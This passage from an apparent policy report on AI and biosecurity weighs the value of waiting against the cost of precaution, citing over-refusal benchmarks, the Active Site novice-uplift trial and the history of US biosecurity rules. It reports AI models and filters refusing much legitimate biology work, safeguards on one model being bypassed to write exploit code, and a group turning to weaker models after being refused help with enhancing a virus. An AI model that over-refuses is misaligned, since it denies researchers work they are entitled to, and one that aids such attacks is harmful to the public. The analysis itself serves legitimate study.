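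Most laboratory escapes have caused far less lasting harm. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported incidents between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Of the seven well-known cases they examine in detail, only the 1977 virus spread worldwide. In the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, a military plant released anthrax into the air. The official count of 66 deaths may be too low. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended without becoming an epidemic. How long the harm lasts therefore depends more on whether a disease is contagious than on how deadly it is.

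COVID-19 shows that the losses from a single pandemic can last for very different lengths of time. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in that period. The estimate also includes COVID-19 deaths that countries did not record and deaths from disrupted health care. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021 and fell to 3.3 million in 2023, but the virus still circulates.

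WHO reports that the COVID-19 pandemic, at its worst, wiped out almost a decade of gains in life expectancy, but that by 2023 life expectancy was back to its earlier level for women and only slightly below its 2019 level overall. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from current death rates, so it can return to normal even though the deaths are permanent. An analyst who uses it to measure the damage will wrongly conclude that most of the harm was temporary.

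Economic losses are easier to repair. World output fell in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year. The goods and services not produced in 2020 were lost, but the ability to produce them came back. An analyst can reasonably count such a loss only for the years it lasts, and separately add any business or schooling that did not recover.

Experience offers little help in estimating the probability of a collapse so severe that society never rebuilt, because no pandemic has done this to a modern economy. The analyst should enter such a collapse separately, with its own probability, because it can dominate the total even when it is very unlikely. In the release example, if an outbreak had one chance in a thousand of causing a collapse that cost 100,000, roughly a year of world output, this would add 100 to the expected harm from a dangerous model and so double it. A collapse that lasted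 for generations would cost far more than one year's output.

### What vaccines and surveillance can recover

Vaccines can prevent deaths in a pandemic only once they are available. The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial took place on 8 December 2020, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Ghani, 2022). The study estimated that vaccines saved nearly 20 million lives in a year, and a wider roll-out could have prevented another 600,000 deaths, according to CBS News' *COVID-19 vaccines saved nearly 20 million lives in a year, study says* (2022). The 20 million figure depends on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, so it is less certain than a count of deaths. But even if it is much too high, vaccines made a large part of the remaining harm avoidable. They came too late for almost everyone who died in 2020, when deaths worldwide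 were 6.2% above the expected level.

Surveillance can help sooner, by finding an outbreak while it is still small enough to contain. Existing systems are weak. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) says that by the end of 2025 only 18% of countries were reporting their mortality data within a year. Death records are too slow to give early warning, but a country that takes more than a year to report them may also lack good systems for spotting a new disease. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that biological monitoring failed, and calls for governments to build systems that are always ready.

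Better defences could change the decision in the release example even though the weights would remain impossible to recall. If H is the harm a dangerous model would still cause after vaccines and surveillance have reduced it, publishing now is worth 16 − 0.1H. This exceeds the 10.8 from waiting when H is below 52, so defences would have to prevent nearly half of the original harm of 100. The threshold is 52 rather than 40 because the model stays available and keeps bringing its later benefits of 12.

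The estimate of H should also depend on when defences will be ready. For an outbreak that might begin next year, the analyst should count only the vaccines and monitoring that would already be working when it began, and a vaccine against one disease may do nothing against another. Sunstein reports an argument that later generations will be richer and know more, and so will be better able to deal with the problems that reach them. This is a fair reason to expect that people will one day control a circulating virus more cheaply than they can now, but a poor reason to lower H for an outbreak that could begin so soon.

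## Judging which costs of precaution can be undone

Holding back can cause permanent losses too. In the release example, some of the loss of 4 from a year's delay might represent patients who die before a treatment is ready. Such a loss, like the harm from a release, creates option value only if later information could have led someone to avoid it.

### Losses that the calculation already includes

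The company in the release example knows today that waiting means losing the first year's benefits, which are worth 4, and that nothing it learns at the end of the year can recover them. The value of waiting, 10.8, already accounts for this loss. It would be 14.8 if the company could wait and still receive those benefits. Subtracting more because the loss is permanent would count it twice.

Now suppose that a law nobody can ever repeal keeps the weights private. At the end of the year, there is a 90% chance that the company learns the model is safe. It would then publish if it could, but the law prevents this, and it loses 12 in later benefits. Holding back is therefore worth 0, the value of never releasing, instead of 10.8. The law has destroyed both the quasi-option value of 8.8 and the simple option value of 2. Someone who opposes the law on this ground is using the theory correctly.

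Many real costs fall between these two cases. A laboratory that rebuilds its facilities to satisfy a new rule can't get the money back if the government later drops the rule, so the expense is a sunk cost. If officials could first find out whether the danger is real, they would avoid this expense when the danger isn't real, so large one-off costs are a reason to learn before regulating. Running costs, such as a month of blocked queries, are different because postponing the rule by a month avoids a month of them but also gives up a month of protection, and the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits covers both.

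### Capabilities that biologists can't use

When a company loosens a filter, users can immediately do what it no longer blocks, and they have lost only the time they spent waiting. How long they wait depends on who they are, as Anthropic's treatment of biology in Claude Fable 5 illustrates.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the model's safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, to catch almost every question about biology. Those questions went to a less capable model. Anthropic's launch post called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". Silicon Canals reported that a request to explain what a prion is went to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

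The company had a reason for this. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. On 7 August it narrowed the classifiers, which cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85%. People who wanted help with lab results or a biology course had therefore waited about two months. (For nearly three weeks of that time nobody could use Fable 5 at all, for a reason that had nothing to do with biology.)

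Professional biologists waited longer. After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Life scientists can now apply for fuller access to the company's models through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But when access depends on an application, some researchers may regain it more easily than others. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic complains that a similar scheme could favour selected institutions while ordinary researchers, in Brazil for example, get blanket refusals. This is one person's account, but any such process will probably miss some legitimate researchers.

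Two groups measured how often AI models refuse legitimate biology in the first half of 2026. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions differ only in the target, which is an ordinary human protein in the benign version and comes from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin in the riskiest one. They put each request to 19 models five times. These are the refusal rates for six of the models:

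| Model | Ordinary human protein | Regulated pathogen or toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Most of the other models refused fewer than 7% of the benign requests. Refusals of benign requests more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues found no gain in refusals of the riskiest requests, but their test could not have shown one because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Grok 4.20 is better evidence that some over-blocking is avoidable, since it refused most of the riskiest requests and hardly any of the benign ones.

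*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as proposing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which could help in developing an antivenom. It also included 46 tasks with a biological hazard hidden in an attached file. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that the provider runs before the model processes the request. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

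The comparison is slightly biased against the filters, because Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, while many of the routine tasks contain them. They also note that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. Several of the researchers work for companies with an interest in fewer refusals, including Patrick Boyle, who says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration". These problems don't easily explain the wide range across systems, though, since every system faced the same tasks.

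None of these rates measures how much research was lost. A biologist whose request fails can rephrase it, do the work by hand or switch to another model. Judging by the table, she would probably soon find one that helps. If she switches, her loss is the difference between the best model and the best one that will answer. But an attacker can switch too. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a group that wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or cause more harm. When Claude refused, they took the request to a different model with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports tests of 52 models, in which even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous queries. An analyst who lowers the estimate of how much research a safeguard prevents because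 biologists can switch models should therefore also lower the estimate of its benefit.

### Research that does not restart where it stopped

If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, finishing it a year late means 1,000 more deaths, however smoothly the work resumes. This permanent loss is the most serious harm from delaying research. The analyst can estimate it in advance, so it belongs in the payoffs alongside the first year's 4.

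Such estimates are easy to exaggerate after the event. In 2025 the Trump administration ended funding for a group running a pilot project on a type of hantavirus, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Hantavirus outbreak research* (2026). The next year, the same type of virus broke out on a cruise ship and apparently killed three people. Scientific American reported that the project almost certainly would not have prevented the outbreak, so blaming the cut for those deaths would exaggerate its harm. A reasonable estimate of the loss from stopping a project is its possible benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. For a single project this is often small, even if stopping many would leave a country much less prepared.

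Expertise is harder to restore than a schedule, because researchers who lose their funding find other work. Suppose that in the release example a vaccine team needs the weights and will disband if it has to wait, reducing the later benefits from 12 to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is still more than the 6 from releasing now but much less than the 10.8 it would be worth if the team stayed together.

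It would be worth paying up to 3.6 to keep the team together for the year, if that were possible. With no prospect of learning whether publication is safe, it would be worth only 2, because the company would publish at the end of the year if it still had the team, for an average gain of 2, and would not publish otherwise. The other 1.6 arises because the team is more valuable when the company will know whether it can publish safely. The argument for keeping options open therefore applies to research teams as well as model weights, and it supports paying scientists through a pause that may turn out to be unnecessary.

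The best measurements of how biosecurity rules affect research come from the US rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the government restricts. Elizabeth Casman led a 2010 analysis of papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the rules. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, her group found an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards.

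Although papers per dollar fell, the same analysis found that the numbers of papers and researchers both grew after 2002. The government had put far more money into the subject after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. Some of the fall in papers per dollar would probably have happened under any rules, because new laboratories cost a lot before they produce anything. The analysis can't separate this effect from the cost of compliance.

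Its findings about people are more worrying because those losses are harder to reverse. Authors left select-agent research at a higher rate than before, while researchers working on a bacterium outside the rules showed no similar change. American scientists also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Repealing the rules would make future experiments cheaper but would not bring back people who had built careers elsewhere.

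The possibility of a rule can also have such effects. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but the result suggests that dropping a threatened rule may not undo its effects.

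### What became of five American rules

Entrenchment, the tendency of a rule to stay in force after the reason for it has gone, is what would make regulation the irreversible step. Five US cases give some idea of how often it happens:

| Rule | Legal basis | Started | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA guidelines | Conditions of federal funding | 1976 | Officials relaxed them in steps by 1982, but they still exist |
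| Select-agent rules | Acts of Congress | 1996 | Still in force, and stricter since 2001 |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | White House decision | October 2014 | Officials lifted it in December 2017 |
| Executive order on AI | Presidential order | October 2023 | A new president revoked it in January 2025 |
| Controls on two Anthropic models | Export-control directive | 12 June 2026 | Officials lifted them on 30 June 2026 |

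Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, came closest of these cases to a full cycle of precaution, learning and relaxation. In 1974 a group of scientists called for a worldwide halt to certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 researchers met at Asilomar in California to replace the halt with rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines at first applied only to researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

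By 1978 the guidelines were clearly stricter than necessary. The version that took effect that December included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change, which had to appear in the official gazette 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public. The director of NIH then decided. NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly after that. In January 1980 it eased the requirements for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether, after representatives of local safety committees wrote to request changes.

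In his foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that all this set the research back by two or three years at most. Walters served three terms on the advisory committee, so he was partly judging his own committee, but he does criticise the early guidelines. He thinks their main fault may have been the lack of a clear process for revising them, more than their initial strictness. Without one, a proposal to relax the rules could look like a proposal to break them. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Such rules can last a long time because they hold up the experiments that would justify ending them.

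The pause on gain-of-function research also ended, but it lasted longer than the reasons for it required. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, until officials had worked out how to assess them. NIH at first halted 21 projects and later exempted 10. The government's biosecurity advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016, but NIH did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017, when a process for reviewing such proposals one by one was ready. Researchers therefore spent about 19 of the 38 months waiting for officials to act on advice they already had.

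A similar restriction returned in May 2025, when an executive order required agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the White House had produced a new oversight policy, which was due within 120 days. Any delay in producing the policy prolongs the suspension. Scientists who had rebuilt their research programmes after 2017 now faced the possibility of losing them again.

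Select-agent rules are the only ones in the table that rest directly on acts of Congress. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, a 1996 law required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. Congress restricted who could have access to them after the anthrax letters, and strengthened the rules again in 2002. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says the 2002 laws require officials to review and republish the list, so officials can remove individual pathogens, but they can't abolish the system. Critics have long worried that the rules hinder defensive research, and *Pathogen Security* cites a warning that this might leave society more vulnerable to biological threats.

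However, the select-agent rules may have lasted thirty years without being entrenched. Anthrax is as deadly as it was in 1996, and people might still misuse it. A rule that lasts because it is still needed is working as intended. Critics would need to show that a cheaper version would protect people equally well, and they can't do that with the figures on papers per dollar.

The executive order on AI, by contrast, lasted less than 15 months. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it set a much lower size threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its revocation shows that a major AI rule can be undone. But the order ended because a different party won an election, and nobody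 had shown in the meantime that the danger was small. A president who wanted it back could sign another.

The controls of June 2026 lasted only 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls were therefore a response to hacking risk rather than biological risk. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

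Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the controls prevented little harm, though Anthropic was not a neutral judge. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after his department evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

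Even so, not everything went back to how it had been. The new classifier stayed, and it interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one. According to Noqta, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. A business deciding whether to build on such a model has to allow for another shutdown. A manager quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions on foreign staff could slow the repair of security flaws. If attackers used a flaw during such a delay, lifting the controls would not undo the damage.

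### Why some rules ended and others stayed

The rules differ most clearly in who could end them. The director of NIH could change the recombinant-DNA guidelines, a president could revoke an executive order, and the commerce secretary could withdraw his own directive. Only Congress can repeal the select-agent laws. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress also proposed legislation on recombinant-DNA research, ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete halt until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had become law, relaxing the guidelines in 1980 and 1981 might have required new legislation.

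Whether evidence could answer the worry behind the rule also mattered. In the 1970s scientists feared that ordinary experiments might accidentally create a dangerous organism, and each year of uneventful work with the laboratory strain made that less likely. The June 2026 controls responded to a particular technique, which engineers could block and government testers could check. But no experiment can show that nobody will ever try to use anthrax as a weapon. A rule against deliberate misuse can therefore keep its justification indefinitely, because if no attack occurs, its supporters can credit the rule.

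Most worries about AI and biology concern deliberate misuse, which makes them more like the select-agent case than the Asilomar one. A regulator can reduce the problem by tying the rule to something measurable. For example, a rule could bar developers from publishing a model while it gives novices substantially more help than other resources do. A test could then end the ban, which would not be possible if the ban applied for as long as terrorists might want the model.

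The people a rule burdens also need a way to press for change. Relaxing the recombinant-DNA guidelines helped most laboratories in the field at once, and their local safety committees could write to the body that made the decision. Anthropic could assign its own staff to work with the government for two weeks. Select-agent researchers are a smaller group, and an official who relaxed their rules shortly before an attack would get the blame for it. This last explanation is plausible, but none of the evidence here tests it.

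Five American cases are too few to give a reliable rate of entrenchment, and the formal status of the rules can mislead in both directions. The recombinant-DNA guidelines never ended, and universities still apply them, as the University of Mary Washington's *Projects Involving Recombinant DNA* confirms. But by the early 1980s they no longer restricted most of the experiments they had once covered, so classing them as permanent because they still exist would miss how far they had been relaxed.

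In the release example, the relevant probability is that the hold would end if the model proved safe. This can be very different from the probability that the hold would end at some point. A rule that ends at the next election, whatever the tests show, may release a dangerous model and would not release a safe one any sooner. How likely a permanent hold must be before that risk outweighs the case for waiting is a separate calculation. Expiry dates and similar devices can make a permanent hold less likely.

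Most of the precautions that now restrict biologists' use of AI in the United States are the kind that is easiest to withdraw. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the risky requests she describes. The company can loosen such a filter without a legislature's approval, as it did in August, so biologists have less reason to fear that today's block will be permanent. But because no law requires the filter, a developer under commercial pressure could also drop it before anyone had shown that it was no longer needed.

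## Estimating what waiting would teach, and how soon

A rule that ends when a test comes out well can end only if someone runs the test. The release example assumed that this would happen and that the company would know for certain at the end of the first year whether its model was dangerous. A real company might learn much less, or learn it too late. To value waiting, an analyst has to estimate which findings could arrive before the decision, how likely each one is, and whether any would change the decision.

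Learning by waiting means getting information that comes with time and testing, such as the results of a laboratory trial. Learning by doing means getting information that comes only from wider use of the technology, as when a drug's rare side effects appear after millions of people have taken it. Only learning by waiting is a reason to hold back, because holding back postpones any information that comes only from use, along with the technology's benefits. This distinction matters most when deciding how fast to widen access.

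Whether waiting can provide a particular kind of evidence depends on the decision. Reports of attempted misuse arise only when people are using a model, so a company that has not yet launched its model can't get them by waiting. But a company that already hosts its model and is deciding whether to publish the weights will receive such reports while it waits.

### What quiet years teach

The cheapest way to learn is to see whether anything goes wrong. For rare disasters, this teaches very little. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has created a real biological danger. If the danger is real, it causes a disaster with a probability of 1% a year, and if it isn't, AI never causes one. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The chance of this, if the danger is real, was 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. By Bayes' rule, the official should now believe in the danger with probability

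(0.5 × 0.904) / (0.5 × 0.904 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475.

Ten quiet years have lowered her belief from 50% to 47.5%. It would take almost 220 to bring it down to 10%. Each quiet year is weak evidence because it is nearly as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

A disaster would show at once that the danger is real, but the harm that waiting was supposed to avoid would already have happened. Less serious events are more useful if they happen more often. Suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a 10% chance each year that the police uncover a serious plot that relied on AI. Ten years without one would lower the official's belief to 26%. Waiting is less informative when detection is worse. If the police were half as likely to uncover such a plot, the same ten years would lower the belief only to about 37%.

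Two further problems make years without an outbreak even less informative about AI. If a company keeps its weights private, the absence of an outbreak is no evidence of what would have happened if it had published them. Models also keep improving, so ten uneventful years with weak models would reveal little about the first year with a strong one. A developer that proposes to "wait and see" should therefore be able to name the test whose results it is waiting for.

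### What the largest trial found

The best available test of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from Active Site, a research non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

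Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

Other measures looked slightly better for AI. People who had it got further on 21 of the 22 steps that were tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with a very large effect but are consistent with a modest one.

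The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These figures show how much a finding of "no significant difference" should change someone's mind. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it had no effect. If it doubled them, the trial would miss this 64% of the time. If it had no effect, the trial would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The analyst's belief in a doubling should therefore fall from 50% to about 40%. A belief in a tripling should fall further, from 50%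 to 22%. (The actual result is a little more reassuring than this, since the group with AI did slightly worse.)

We can learn more from an eight-week laboratory trial than from ten years without an incident, even if the trial is too small to detect a doubling reliably. By a rough calculation, the trial would have needed about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Laboratory success is only part of what an attacker would need. The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but harder in that they had only eight weeks and could use the models only during sessions. Two in five of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

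The participants were also novices, whereas some of the most serious worries are about trained biologists, who need less help to do something dangerous and may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, expects such trials to be substantially harder, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

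Other evidence about skilled work is mixed and doesn't measure uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and they often had the knowledge they needed but used it only after a one-sentence hint. A skilled user might supply such hints without trying, which is another reason not to assume that results from novices apply to experts.

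### What forecasters made of the evidence

A trial measures success at laboratory tasks, but a decision-maker needs to know the chance of an outbreak. So far, the only way to estimate that chance from trial results is to ask people for their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

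Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Anyone who took the survey literally should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. But when the institute later asked a new panel a similar question, the median was still 0.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the panels were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, this suggests that people may respond less to a result when it arrives than they say in advance they will.

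Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe that second survey. Before the results of the Active Site trial were available, they asked 77 people to predict them. The panel consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. These were the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

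| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Because these errors are in opposite directions, an analyst can't correct expert opinion just by shifting it up or down. That is a good argument for running trials instead of relying on more surveys. The virologists' poor results may be partly due to chance, as there were only 17 of them.

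After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a fairly large change for a trial with so little statistical power, but the forecasters had also learned that novices struggle more than they had thought, with or without AI.

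The trial also seems to have narrowed the disagreement among forecasters. At first, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may reflect people moving towards the group rather than learning from the trial.

### How quickly findings arrive and go out of date

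The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR expects later trials to be quicker because the methods now exist, but a developer typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch.

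METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using faster tests for each new model in between. If a trial finds a problem with a hosted model, the company can tighten its safeguards. The proposal explicitly excludes releases that nobody can roll back. A company that wants to publish a model's weights would have to wait for the trial to finish, so the trial's length largely determines how much is lost by waiting.

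Written and computer-based tests can fit into a launch schedule. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public launch. They found no clear jump in the model's biological abilities. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders, but OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

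So less than three weeks of testing led to a change in the product. But the fault was in the safeguards, which are much easier to test than a model's effect on a novice's laboratory work. Safeguards also matter little in deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because users could remove them.

Quick tests of ability have become less useful as models have improved. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk, so a harder test can still be worth running. But a high score doesn't guarantee practical help. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on problems in their own specialities. It was also one of the models that novices used in the Active Site trial, where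 AI made no significant difference.

To predict the next trial's result, it helps to know why the models made no difference in this one. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If that was the obstacle, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They compared the participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks.

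One of the three core tasks began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got past an early part of this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task. That is 21% of the 56, which makes laboratory skill look like the main obstacle, but 41% of the 29, which suggests that bad advice from the models explains much of the failure. The higher figure may exaggerate how well the others would have done with good advice, because the people who got the plan right may have been more capable.

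The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience was never a reliable defence, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They draw on the experience of scientists at SecureBio, which also took part in the reanalysis, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. But the trial gives their argument some support, because five novices completed the core tasks without AI.

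Forecasters, by contrast, expected little change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published.

Reassuring results go out of date faster than worrying ones. If a trial finds that a model helps novices a lot, later and stronger models will probably help at least as much, but if it finds no help, the next model may still help them. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that a model launched in late 2026 is safe.

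Trial results stay relevant longer when the trial tests the exact model a company might publish, because that model doesn't change while the company waits. The results can still become outdated if users become more skilled or other people build tools that make the model more useful. Trials of leading closed models can also give early warning about open-weight ones. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months in biology, as they seem to in general ability, testing today's best closed model promptly would show roughly what the models people can download next year will be able to do.

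### What a trial is worth

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, produced various results. Their answers make it possible to put a price on a trial. The last column assumes that an outbreak costs $1 trillion:

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median yearly risk of a major outbreak | Added expected loss per year |
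|---|---|---|
| 5% (no uplift) | 0.3% | – |
| 25% | 0.7% | $4 billion |
| 50% | 1.3% | $10 billion |

Suppose a restriction would cost $3 billion a year in lost research and other benefits, and would remove all the added risk. If the trial finds no uplift, the restriction would be a waste of money. If 25% of novices succeed, it would bring a net gain of $1 billion a year, and if 50% do, a net gain of $7 billion a year. The trial has value because its result can change the decision.

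The value of a trial depends on how likely each result is. Suppose the probabilities are 80% for no uplift, 15% for the middle result and 5% for the worst. Without a trial, the restriction would save $1.1 billion a year on average, less than its cost, so the government should not adopt it. With a trial, the government would adopt the restriction only if the trial found one of the two worse results, for an average gain of 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 7 = $0.5 billion a year. Even if those results had probabilities of only 1% and 0.1%, the trial would be worth $17 million a year, several times what the Active Site trial cost. These figures assume that the trial gives the right answer, but they are high enough to justify paying for a bigger one.

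Now suppose that the restriction costs $12 billion a year. Even the worst trial result adds only $10 billion in expected losses, so the government should reject the restriction whatever the trial finds. The trial therefore has no value for this decision.

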